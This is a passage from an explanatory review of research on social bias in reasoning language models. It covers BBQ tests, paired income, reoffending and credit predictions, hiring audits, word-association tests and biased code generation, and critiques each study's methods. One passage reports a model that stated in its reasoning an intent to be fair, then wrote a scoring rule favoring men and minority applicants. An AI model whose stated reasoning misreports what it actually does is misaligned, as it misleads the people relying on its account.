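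Confusion may cause both the hesitation and the wrong answer, just as it may cause both longer reasoning and errors in mathematics. The count is still a useful warning sign, and a better one than length.

Luo and colleagues then read 50 traces with at least two turns and wrong answers, and noticed two recurring faults. The first, stereotype repetition, is when the model uses a stereotype as its main reason for an answer without support from the passage. The second, irrelevant information, is when it invents or brings in details that the passage doesn't contain. Three annotators looked for these faults in 300 randomly chosen traces with wrong answers, and found the first in 85% and the second in 74%. The annotators agreed moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.51 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

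The high percentages are less informative than they seem. When the passage doesn't contain the answer, a model that names a person can justify its choice with almost nothing but a stereotype or an invented detail. The annotators also read only traces that ended in a wrong answer. Models might mention the same stereotypes before correctly answering "unknown", in which case the presence of stereotypes wouldn't explain the errors.

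In *Mind the Gap*, Hira, Goyal and colleagues tested models on a version of BBQ in English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. They found that reasoning traces often contained stereotypes that did not appear in the final answers, so a stereotype in a trace does not necessarily lead to a stereotyped answer.

### Taking the biased steps out

Wu, Nian and colleagues compared reasoning traces that ended in right answers with those that ended in wrong ones. They asked GPT-4o to rate each step from 0 (no bias) to 4 (extreme bias). Steps in traces that ended in wrong answers tended to get higher ratings. The bias often grew after the opening steps, in which the reasoning model usually restates the passage and question.

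Some mistakes did not involve a stereotype. In one group of 186 questions that the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model got wrong and its sibling model got right, 160 had the non-negative wording. The reasoning model often read "Who did not forget about the meeting?" as if it asked who forgot, reasoned correctly from that misreading, and chose the wrong person. The larger reasoning model made this mistake less often, and its errors coincided more consistently with biased reasoning steps.

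To test whether biased steps cause wrong answers, the researchers gave the reasoning models' traces to the siblings, with and without the steps that GPT-4o had marked as biased. They used only questions that the reasoning model had answered incorrectly. The table gives the siblings' accuracy.

| Sibling | Who was wrong at first | With the full trace (%) | Without the biased steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
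| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Reasoning model only | 5.0 | 56.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Both models | 2.3 | 12.0 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Reasoning model only | 16.0 | 87.7 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Both models | 1.7 | 54.0 |

A reasoning trace can lead a model to a wrong answer that it would not otherwise give. In the first and third rows, the siblings originally answered every question correctly, but got only 5% and 16% right after being given the other model's full trace. Removing the marked steps restored much of the lost accuracy.

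It is less clear that the *bias* in those steps was responsible. GPT-4o's prompt included the correct answer, so it could easily have marked a step as biased because the step argued for the wrong person. Removing such steps would raise accuracy whether or not they contained a stereotype. Removing an equal number of wrong but unbiased steps would have been a useful control. The researchers also had no human labels to check GPT-4o's ratings against.

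In the first row, the Llama model scored only 56.7% when given the trace without its biased steps, although it had answered all of these questions correctly on its own. Either the judge missed many misleading steps, or the unbiased steps still favored the wrong answer. In the rows where both models had been wrong, part of the improvement may be luck, because a model that retries questions it missed will get some of them right.

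### Remedies

Deleting biased steps requires a judge, and in this experiment the judge had access to the correct answer. Wu, Nian and colleagues therefore devised Answer Distribution as Bias Proxy (ADBP), which relies only on changes in the model's own answers. It makes the model answer after each step of its trace, much as Caldarella and colleagues did to find abandoned answers. If the answer changes along the way, ADBP shows the model its last answer and the most common alternative, each with the steps that led to it, and the model chooses between them. Otherwise, the answer is kept.

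Suppose the forced answers to the Uber question are, in order, "unknown", "unknown", "unknown" and "grandfather". The model then has to compare the reasoning for its last answer, "grandfather", with the reasoning for the most common alternative, "unknown", so it can still choose an early answer that was right.

In the researchers' test, ADBP corrected 38% to 60% of the reasoning models' mistakes. But the test included only questions the models had got wrong, so it couldn't measure how often ADBP would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Luo and colleagues ran ADBP on the whole benchmark, along with majority voting over several traces and their own method. The table shows accuracy on ambiguous contexts before the slash and on disambiguated contexts after it.

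| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (%) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reasoning | 84.3 / 86.2 | 78.9 / 90.5 |
| Majority vote | 88.4 / 86.9 | 83.4 / 90.0 |
| ADBP | 86.3 / 85.2 | 82.5 / 90.5 |
| Self-review | 91.0 / 84.3 | 87.0 / 89.1 |

ADBP helped much less here than in the first test, where it corrected about half of the 8-billion-parameter model's mistakes or a little more. The Llama model was wrong on 21.1% of ambiguous questions, so correcting the same share without losing any right answers would have raised its accuracy by 10 to 13 points. The actual gain was 3.6 points.

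Luo and colleagues' own remedy is to have the model review its reasoning after it answers. A second prompt contains the reasoning, definitions of stereotype repetition and irrelevant information, and a request for a corrected answer. In ambiguous contexts, this gave the highest accuracy and roughly halved the bias scores, from 6.6% to 3.3% and from 7.9% to 4.0%. The models were also less likely to produce stereotypical continuations on BOLD, which has no answer options.

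The review slightly reduced accuracy in disambiguated contexts, by 1.9 points for the Qwen model and 1.4 for the Llama model. A warning against unsupported conclusions makes a model more likely to answer "unknown", sometimes even when the passage supports a specific answer. Much of the fall in the bias scores came from the models making fewer mistakes, since the scores measure bias per question rather than per mistake.

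The results also do not show that the two definitions were essential. On the Llama model, the review raised accuracy on ambiguous questions by 8.1 points with both definitions, 7.1 with only the definition of stereotype repetition, and 6.3 with only the definition of irrelevant information. Majority voting achieved more than half the full gain without mentioning bias, which suggests that many of the stereotyped answers would have changed on another attempt.

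### Newer reasoning models

Qwen3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B make far fewer mistakes in ambiguous contexts than the distilled R1 models. For *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 250,976 traces by running all 31,372 BBQ questions on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-120B, the last at both low and medium effort. They gave each model a simple prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a guided prompt that also told it to use only the passage and watch for bias.

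Error rates in ambiguous contexts were between 0.16% and 2.28%, while the distilled models that Luo and colleagues tested had rates of 8.3% to 21.1%. The stereotyped share of the 0.16% to 2.28% ranged from 48.4% to 82.7% across conditions and was above half in most of them. Errors were more frequent in disambiguated contexts (6.98% to 29.15%), but at most 4.4% of them were stereotyped. Most errors in disambiguated contexts were answers of "unknown" when the passage contained the answer.

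The guided prompt made Qwen3-14B too cautious. It lowered the error rate in ambiguous contexts from 1.30% to 0.16% but raised it in disambiguated ones from 11.06% to 29.15%. For every 1,000 questions of each kind, it prevented about 11 errors on the ambiguous ones and caused about 181 on the disambiguated ones, which a test of ambiguous questions alone would miss.

Ramineni and colleagues then examined which reasoning habits precede a stereotyped answer. They defined six labels, including assumptions about a group, outside knowledge about a group, reflection on the question's intent, and explicit acknowledgment of possible bias. The "overthinking" label covers excessive doubt, including traces that return to the same options more than three times. It therefore measures wavering, not token count or whether the model had already found the right answer.

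The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 applied the labels. Two people had labeled about 100 traces by hand, and the model's labels agreed well with theirs on overthinking and group assumptions, but only moderately on acknowledgment of bias and outside knowledge of the topic. These labels are better tested than the GPT-4o ratings in the earlier study, though on a small sample.

The researchers used logistic regression to relate the labels to stereotyped answers. This method estimates how the odds of an outcome change when a feature is present and the others stay fixed. The analysis covered about 125,000 traces from the two Qwen3 models and controlled for prompt, context type, BBQ category and model. Overthinking was the strongest predictor among the habits, stronger even than explicit assumptions about a group. Its effect was larger in ambiguous contexts, with a reported odds ratio of 2.34.

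This agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding about repeated turns, but it comes from different models and far more data. Stereotyped answers often follow reasoning that wavers but isn't openly prejudiced, so a filter that looks only for offensive statements would miss many of them. However, the regression controls for each question's category but not its difficulty, so difficulty may explain part of the link.

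Stereotyped mistakes were also rare, at 0.72% of the Qwen3 answers, or about 900. On traces held back for testing, the regression very reliably ranked stereotyped answers above the rest. Some of that success must come from the controls, because knowing that a context is ambiguous already helps a good deal in predicting the kind of mistake.

The study also found that when GPT-OSS-120B reasoned at medium instead of low effort, a smaller proportion of its wrong answers followed the stereotype. If wavering caused stereotyped answers and more effort led to more wavering, one might expect that proportion to rise. Two effort levels on one model are limited evidence, but this comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test of reasoning length in these BBQ studies, and it suggests that longer reasoning is not harmful here.

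Stronger models make so few mistakes in BBQ's ambiguous contexts that the benchmark can no longer show much about how reasoning affects their bias. Its questions also name the social groups openly, and a model can learn to be careful whenever it sees such a name. A good score may therefore not carry over to decisions in which sex or race is one detail among many.

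## Paired decisions on income, reoffending and credit

Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, tested three reasoning models on predictions about income, reoffending and credit, using records in which sex or race is only a small detail. Changing only a person's sex or race changed the answer about five times as often with reasoning on as with it off. But most of these changes had no consistent direction, and it is unclear how many were bias because the study did not test how often harmless edits also change the answer.

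### Flip rate and group disparity

The records came from three public data sets, 5,000 from each. On Adult, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. On COMPAS, it predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and on Credit, whether a cardholder will miss the next payment. A fixed template turned each record into a short description, and a program produced a second version by switching male and female, or White and non-White on COMPAS. The two versions differed only in that word and any pronouns.

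Pan and colleagues gave these counterfactual pairs to Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked for a yes-or-no answer. They switched reasoning off by supplying an empty reasoning block.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench* that swapping only a word, as this test does, doesn't meet the stricter causal definition of counterfactual fairness, which would also consider how someone's job or criminal record might have differed if they had been of another sex or race.

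Suppose there are N pairs. In m of them only the male or White version gets a yes, and in w of them only the female or non-White version does. The two measures are then:

> counterfactual flip rate = (m + w) ÷ N
>
> group disparity = |m − w| ÷ N

Group disparity is usually the difference between two groups' rates of "yes" answers. Here every record appears once in each group, so pairs with matching answers cancel out and only the flips affect the difference. The formula reproduces the paper's figures. For QwQ on COMPAS, m is 82 and w is 269, so the disparity is (269 − 82) ÷ 5,000, or 3.7%.

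One measure can rise while the other stays still, as in this invented example with 100 pairs:

| | Yes for the man only | Yes for the woman only | Flip rate | Group disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 2 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Reasoning on | 7 | 5 | 12% | 2% |

With reasoning on, six times as many people get an answer that depends on their sex, but men's advantage as a group is no larger. Someone refused a loan because of one word has a complaint whether or not the model favors one group overall. But group disparity is the more relevant measure for showing such favoritism, because arbitrary changes of answer tend to cancel out in it.

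### More flips, but no consistent change in disparity

The table shows the pooled results for the 41,404 pairs in which the model gave a usable answer to both versions, with reasoning on and off.

| | Same answer, reasoning on | Different answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer, reasoning off** | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| **Different answers, reasoning off** | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning removed 620 flips and created 3,508, and another 68 occurred both with and without it. The flip rate therefore rose from 1.7% (688 pairs) to 8.6% (3,576 pairs).

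Pan and colleagues emphasize that reasoning creates over five times as many flips as it resolves. This ratio is easy to misread because 40,716 matching pairs could become flips, while only 688 flips could be resolved. Reasoning resolved 90% of those 688, and the 9.9% that still differed is close to the 8.6% of matching pairs that became flips. The important result is that reasoning raised the overall flip rate in all nine combinations of model and data set.

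| Data set | Model | Flip rate, off / on (%) | Group disparity, off / on (%) | Both answers "no" with reasoning off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Qwen3 | 2.1 / 7.9 | 1.2 / 0.6 | 74.4 |
| Adult | QwQ | 3.2 / 9.0 | 2.1 / 0.4 | 83.0 |
| Adult | R1-Distill | 2.0 / 13.3 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 74.3 |
| COMPAS | Qwen3 | 2.9 / 6.9 | 1.0 / 0.1 | 63.1 |
| COMPAS | QwQ | 0.3 / 7.0 | 0.3 / 3.7 | 99.6 |
| COMPAS | R1-Distill | 0.3 / 12.5 | 0.3 / 3.7 | 94.8 |
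| Credit | Qwen3 | 0.5 / 2.1 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 63.5 |
| Credit | QwQ | 2.5 / 12.0 | 2.1 / 2.6 | 92.6 |
| Credit | R1-Distill | 0.2 / 9.7 | 0.0 / 1.4 | 99.5 |

Group disparity rose in four combinations, fell in four and stayed the same in one. An auditor using only this measure could conclude that reasoning helps or hurts, depending on the model and data set. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is one reason earlier studies disagree.

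### Models that nearly always answered "no"

With reasoning off, QwQ answered "no" to both versions of 4,981 of the 5,000 COMPAS records, and R1-Distill did the same for 4,971 of 4,995 Credit records (last column of the table). This is a problem for the baseline, because a model that always answers "no" has a flip rate of zero and no group disparity only because it ignores the record. Any model that starts to distinguish between records will look less fair by comparison.

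Group disparity rose only in the four combinations where more than 90% of pairs had two "no" answers at baseline. In the other five, which had more varied baseline answers, it fell four times and stayed level once. With so few combinations this could be a coincidence, but nearly constant baseline answers would produce the same pattern, because disparity that starts low has little room to fall.

An argument in the paper itself points the same way. Suppose reasoning changes a share p of "no" answers to "yes", independently for the two members of a pair. A pair that starts with two "no" answers becomes a flip if exactly one of them changes, which has this probability:

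> 2 × p × (1 − p)

For QwQ on COMPAS, p was about 0.52, so if the two answers in each pair had changed independently, about half of the 4,981 pairs would have become flips. Only about 350 did, because the two versions share nearly all their text and their answers usually changed together. Assuming independence greatly overestimates the number of flips, but it correctly predicts that created flips will outnumber resolved ones in all nine combinations. The formula does not include sex or race. Any process that changes many answers will create more flips than it resolves if nearly all pairs match at the start.

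Refusals affect the baseline too. R1-Distill mostly refused to predict reoffending with reasoning off, which left 1,430 usable pairs out of 5,000, and these may not be typical. The flip rate also omits a form of unequal treatment, in which a model answers for a White defendant but refuses for a non-White one.

Qwen3 provides the fairest comparison because it was the only model trained to answer without reasoning, and its baseline answers varied the most. Its flip rate across the three data sets rose from 1.8% without reasoning to 5.6% with it. The baseline problem therefore exaggerates the effect of reasoning on flips but doesn't explain all of it.

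Pan and colleagues report no accuracy figures, although all three data sets record what actually happened. This is a serious omission because reasoning changed the predictions a great deal. QwQ's rate of predicting that a defendant would reoffend rose by about 52 percentage points. If its predictions became much more accurate, the extra flips might be a side effect of the model beginning to use the evidence. Otherwise, reasoning made the model less consistent for no benefit.

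### Following a pair along the trace

To see when the two answers separate, Pan and colleagues divided each trace into ten equal parts and forced an answer after each, much as Caldarella and colleagues did line by line. They recorded the probability of "yes" against "no" instead of only the answer. If Pₖ is that probability after k parts, the gap for a pair is:

> gapₖ = Pₖ(male or White version) − Pₖ(female or non-White version)

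In pairs where reasoning created a flip, the average size of the gap grew from 0.024 with reasoning off to 0.835 at the end of the trace. In pairs where reasoning resolved a flip, it shrank from 0.143 to 0.022. In both groups, one member of each pair kept its first answer throughout, while the other drifted away from it in created flips and towards it in resolved ones.

Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers sorted the pairs. When only "yes" and "no" are possible, exactly one answer must change for a pair to go from matching to differing, or from differing to matching. The measurements also show that the movement is gradual and ends in high confidence.

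High confidence isn't a sign of bias either. The model has usually written out its conclusion by the end of a trace, so a forced answer will be close to certain whatever led to it. Pan and colleagues interpret the growing gap as biased reasoning building up, and they show one pair in which Qwen3's reasoning about income refers to gender. They do not count how many of the 3,508 created flips have traces like that.

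### Would a harmless edit do the same?

The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so Pan and colleagues argue that sampling noise can't explain the extra flips. This is reasonable, but a model that always gives the same answer to the same text can still react to any small change in it.

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested Laya, a small model that scores job applicants without generating text. Laya gave identical scores in seven runs on the same 572 CVs. But adding a single line about gender, ethnicity or origin, or just a name, pushed 12% to 24% of shortlisted candidates out of the top five. The line "Gender: Male" removed 17.6% of them and "Gender: Female" removed 15.7%, so Laya was reacting more to the presence of an extra line than to its content.

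Long traces probably make this sensitivity worse. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues gave models identical prompts with greedy decoding and varied only the type and number of GPUs and the number of prompts processed at once. These settings change the order in which the model adds numbers, which produces tiny rounding differences. When two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the trace may then diverge.

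Across 12 hardware settings, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for an instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size. Even "greedy" results are therefore not fully repeatable. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) reports the same problem in six small models, where changing only the number format changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts. If rounding can redirect a reasoning trace, so can changing "he" to "she", and reasoning would then raise the flip rate even if the model had no bias.

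The remedy is a placebo edit, a change of similar size that shouldn't affect the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used one to test two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's sex was irrelevant to the diagnosis. In one version they swapped the sex, and in another they reworded one sentence, changing a similar share of the tokens.

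The 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer on 14.9% of questions after the sex swap and on 14.1% after the placebo rewording, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer on 7.4% and 6.0%, which suggests that sex had a small effect beyond the model's general sensitivity to wording. Without the placebo, both models would have looked far more responsive to sex than they were.

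Comparing an edit with repeated runs of the same prompt is not enough. In another medical test, Yang and colleagues found 14 effects larger than the variation between runs, but 12 disappeared when they compared the edits with rewordings instead. Their method may be slightly too strict, since rewording a sentence can accidentally change its meaning, but it can still detect bias. When they swapped the gender in short biographies, two Qwen3 models with reasoning off gave "professor" a lower probability relative to "nurse" if the new version described a woman. This shift was clear, but for the larger model it added only 0.7 percentage points to the flip rate.

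Pan and colleagues did not use a placebo edit in their main experiment or their appendices. The appendices show that dividing the traces into 5 or 20 parts gives similar curves. The appendices also include a repeat of the experiment on Gemma and Llama models, with 614 flips created and 82 resolved. This is useful evidence that the result is not limited to Qwen models, but all of it comes from changing sex or race.

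A suitable placebo would be easy to add. The template could say "This individual" instead of "This person", for instance. The quantity to compare with reasoning on and off would then be:

> excess flip rate = flip rate after changing sex or race − flip rate after the placebo edit

Suppose the placebo flipped 1.0% of pairs with reasoning off and 8.0% with it on. The excess would be 0.7% with reasoning off and 0.6% with it on, so reasoning would have made the models more erratic but no more biased. If the placebo flipped 1.0% in both cases, nearly all of the increase in flips would be due to sex or race.

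### The direction of the new flips

Until someone runs that test, the direction of the flips is the best available evidence of bias. If a model reacts arbitrarily to a changed word, about half the flips should go in each direction. The table shows the number of created flips in which only one version got a "yes".

| Model | Adult: man only / woman only | COMPAS: White only / non-White only | Credit: man only / woman only |
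|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 186 / 176 | 170 / 174 | 61 / 44 |
| QwQ | 231 / 212 | 82 / 269 | 232 / 363 |
| R1-Distill | 337 / 309 | 63 / 116 | 276 / 207 |

On income, men got the higher prediction in 754 of the 1,451 created flips (52%), a split that chance could easily produce. A stereotype that men earn more should have produced a larger imbalance. Opposite biases could be canceling out, for instance if the models favored men in some occupations and women in others, but the paper does not test this.

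The COMPAS results are more troubling, and they are the study's strongest evidence of social bias. In 77% of QwQ's created flips and 65% of R1-Distill's, the model predicted that only the non-White version of the defendant would reoffend. Arbitrary flips would almost never split so unevenly. Qwen3, the model with the most varied baseline, showed no such imbalance. Some of the imbalance in the other two models might be a reaction to the unusual label "Non-White", and testing specific groups would help to settle this.

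On Credit, the two models with large imbalances were QwQ, which more often predicted a missed payment for the woman, and R1-Distill, which more often predicted one for the man.

The direction of the flips also shows changes that the disparity figures don't. With reasoning off, QwQ predicted a high income for only the man in 134 pairs and for only the woman in 27. With reasoning on, the numbers were 235 and 217, so the tilt towards men almost disappeared even though the flip rate nearly tripled. On Credit, the same model predicted that only the man would miss a payment in 114 pairs and only the woman in 10 with reasoning off, compared with 233 and 365 with reasoning on. The tilt reversed, but group disparity rose only from 2.1% to 2.6% because it doesn't measure which group is ahead.

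### Audits of hiring decisions

Hiring studies have the same difficulty separating bias from instability, and recent ones measure the instability directly. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, at their default reasoning effort. The models scored the 572 CVs against job descriptions in 11 occupations, and the five highest-scoring CVs in each occupation formed a shortlist.

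| Model | Shortlist changed by a rerun (%) | Shortlisted candidates excluded after a demographic edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6 | 24.5 to 50.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3 | 3.7 to 14.8 |

Demographic edits changed the shortlists about as much as rerunning the model did, and for GPT-6.1 Sol the edits had a smaller effect than rerunning. Neither model's scores differed significantly between groups.

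The two columns are not quite comparable, however, because a rerun gives every CV a new score, while an edit gives only the edited CV a new score. Reruns therefore have more ways to change a shortlist, and an edit could have a real effect even if it changes the shortlist less than a rerun does. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a single run can't show whether these models are biased. Whether or not they are, candidates have reason to object if their place on the shortlist depends on which run the employer used.

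Morla and colleagues describe an error in how an earlier draft of their paper accounted for noise. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs, and took the ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial disparity. But six random numbers spread out more on average than two do, and with normally distributed noise the ratio would be 2.25 even if there were no disparity. With the correct comparison, they found only a small effect in hiring, where names suggesting White men received the lowest scores.

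Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, audited hiring, lending and medical triage decisions using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In some rankings, they included a placebo by assigning arbitrary group labels to names of the same race and sex. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Being first on the list helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference they measured. They ran most of these tests with reasoning off. In a small exploratory rerun with reasoning on, a slight advantage for Black applicants in hiring ratings shrank.

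Some audits have found larger effects with a consistent direction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with names that signaled race and sex. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, produced gaps of up to 12%, always in favor of Black and female candidates. But Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that GPT-3.5 favored White applicants, while newer models favored Black applicants or neither group.

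Karvonen and Marks had no placebo edit, but they did have another way to test whether race and sex were responsible. In models with open weights, they compared the average internal activity for texts about different groups and took the difference as a direction, u. They then moved the model's activity, v, to the midpoint between the groups, b, along that direction:

> v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

This removes the difference between groups along u and leaves the rest of v unchanged. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. If the models had only been reacting to a changed word, removing this one direction should not have had such a large effect.

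Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, invited Black and female candidates to interview 10% to 11% more often in one setting. Karvonen and Marks examined its reasoning for the 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and not one trace mentioned either. Searching for biased phrases in the traces of Pan and colleagues could therefore miss biased flips too.

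Pan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that reasoning amplifies bias, but its results are mixed. When the prompt described Meta's culture, three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6% to 9% if they answered directly and no measurable gap if the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that condition, the researchers had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version because it rejected nearly everyone, which left little room for a gap to appear.

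Asking for reasons can also make models less fair. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on résumés without names, in which languages and hobbies hinted at ethnicity and sex. Asking for a two- or three-sentence explanation before the verdict did not consistently make the models fairer, and in some cases it increased the disparities. Such short explanations are very different from a reasoning model's trace.

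## Tests in which reasoning lowers bias or leaves it unchanged

Turning reasoning on sharply reduced stereotyped word associations in Claude Opus 4.1, and several models wrote fewer discriminatory programs when they reasoned first. But Gemini's associations hardly changed, and most of the drop in discriminatory programs came from models whose code also got much worse. Reasoning did not measurably reduce cognitive biases such as anchoring. The type of task may explain why these results look better than those on income and reoffending, but there is a good deal of evidence against this.

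### Pairing words with groups

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people sort words. If someone is faster when "career" words share a key with men's names than with women's, the test counts this as an association, even if the person rejects the stereotype. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) used a written version for language models. The model receives a shuffled list of words, such as "salary", "office", "wedding" and "children", and writes one of two names after each, for instance Ben or Julia. If A is the share of career words that go to Ben and B is the share of family words that go to Julia, then:

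> score = A + B − 1

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype every time. If the model assigns five of the seven career words to Ben and three of the seven family words to Julia, the score is 5/7 + 3/7 − 1, or 0.14. A model that writes "Ben" after every word scores 0.

Apsel and Jones tested 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs each.

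| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Only the Claude and Gemini rows compare the same model with thinking on and off. The GPT row compares GPT-4.1 with o3, so other differences between the models could explain the fall. The Llama row shows very little, because Llama was asked to think step by step but also not to include any additional text, so it had nowhere to write the steps.

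Claude's bias fell with thinking on, but the drop in its average score overstates the improvement. Some scores became strongly negative, which lowers the average even though negative scores also show bias. On body weight, for example, the score went from −0.13 to −0.72, meaning that Claude mostly paired "fat" with pleasant words and "thin" with unpleasant ones. Ignoring direction, the average size of Claude's 15 scores fell from 0.61 to 0.32, a drop of about half instead of 69%.

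Gemini's small fall came entirely from age stereotypes, where its score dropped from 0.87 to 0.10. Its average on the other 14 topics rose slightly, from 0.49 to 0.52.

### Why other associations survived

Apsel and Jones repeated the test with neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, to see whether reasoning weakens all automatic associations or only those that developers train models to avoid. "Cause", for instance, tends to occur near words like "damage", and "restore" near words like "peace". When asked directly, the models rated the two kinds of word about equally pleasant, but in the association test they tended to pair words like "restore" with pleasant terms. Reasoning did not significantly change this tendency in any model family.

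Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning leads a model to apply its trained values to its answer. Developers train models not to express racial stereotypes, but they don't train them to treat "cause" and "restore" alike. Their suggestion would also explain why the effect differed so much between companies' models, since each company trains its models differently.

There is little evidence for this explanation. The non-social test used a single set of eight words, and five of the 15 social topics showed no significant change either. Associations with light and dark skin, for example, stayed at 0.99. Apsel and Jones point out that "light" and "dark" have many meanings unrelated to people, so a model may not detect that a stereotype is involved.

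Models' recognition of the test may explain most of the drop in measured bias. A list that pairs "Black" and "White" with words about guilt is easy to recognize as a test of bias, and a model that recognizes it can balance its answers. Its score would then fall without any change in how it treats people elsewhere. Apsel and Jones did not examine the reasoning traces, which could show how often this happened.

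*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) also suggests that training matters. Lee and Lai told models to sort names either in line with a stereotype (men with career) or against it (men with family), and counted the reasoning tokens. In most of the ten tests, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller open models used more tokens when the instruction went against the stereotype. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed this pattern on race and gender, but not in three tests on less sensitive topics. Lee and Lai think its safety training probably made it flag or reject the stereotyped pairings. In this experiment, the stereotype affected the length of the reasoning, not the other way round.

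### Rules written into code

In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to complete functions that score job candidates, college applicants or patients. The inputs included relevant details, such as skills or the severity of symptoms, and sensitive ones, such as gender, race or insurance status. The prompt showed an example of an unbiased function but did not mention fairness.

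The researchers' software then looked for rules such as "if gender is male, add 1". A program counted as biased if it gave different scores to different groups, whichever group it favored. The bias rate, or share of biased programs, fell on average from 0.64 without reasoning to 0.40 with it.

A second measure, preference entropy, describes how evenly a program divides points between groups. If there are K groups and p₁ to p_K are their shares of the points, then:

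> preference entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) ÷ ln K

Entropy is 1 when all groups get the same and close to 0 when one group gets everything. A program that gives men two points and women one has shares of 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.92. The average entropy rose only from 0.81 to 0.83, which could easily be due to chance, and in some models it fell. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes discriminatory rules less common but not less severe.

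The entropy figures are weak evidence, though, because similar rules can have very different entropy. A program that gives men one point and women none has the same one-point gap as the program above, but its entropy is close to 0.

A more serious problem is that the bias rate may have fallen partly because reasoning made the code worse. Sun and colleagues also rated the code with PyLint, a program that checks for errors and poor style. Reasoning lowered this rating by 24% to 70% in four models, and their average bias rate fell from 0.68 to 0.21. In the other five, the rating changed by no more than 6%, and the average bias rate fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. The bias-testing software records bias only when it finds a discriminatory rule, so a broken or unfinished program could be counted as fair.

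Sun and colleagues instead propose that thinking about fairness distracted the models from writing good code. Measuring the bias rate only in programs that run would help settle this. For now, the small change in the five models that kept writing good code is more reliable evidence of how reasoning affects bias.

The researchers tested only one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, at several reasoning budgets. Its bias rate stayed between 0.62 and 0.66 as the budget rose from 64 to 2,048 tokens. The bias rate of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model prompted to reason, fell from 0.56 to 0.35, but the model's code quality again fell, from 0.63 to 0.46.

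Models sometimes stated an intention to be fair in their reasoning traces but wrote code that did not follow it. In one case, a model assessing applicants to a teacher-training program wrote that it should be careful not to disadvantage any group, then wrote a rule that gave an extra point to men and to applicants from minority races.

Sun and colleagues also tried repairing the traces. A detector flagged biased ones, and a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, rewrote them before the original model produced its code. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, condensing the flagged traces cut the bias rate from 0.58 to 0.30, with almost no loss of code quality. The extra text may have contributed to the bias, or Qwen3-Max may have dropped the stereotyped steps as it summarized. When the researchers also told Qwen3-Max to remove biased reasoning, the rate fell to 0.09. On tasks from another benchmark, the full method lowered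 the share of biased programs only from 60.0% to 54.4%.

### Training on reasoning traces

*Reasoning Towards Fairness* (Kabra, Jha and Reddy, 2025) tested whether teaching a model to reason, using training data unrelated to fairness, makes it less biased. A distilled R1 model wrote reasoning traces for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension set in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The researchers then trained three ordinary models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the traces that reached correct answers, and tested them on the age, religion and nationality categories of BBQ.

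They also trained copies of the models on the correct answers alone and prompted the untrained models to think step by step. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models and three categories.

| Method | Ambiguous contexts (%) | Disambiguated contexts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 12 | 74 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 9 | 62 |
| Training on answers only | 69 | 64 |
| Training on traces and answers | 84 | 90 |

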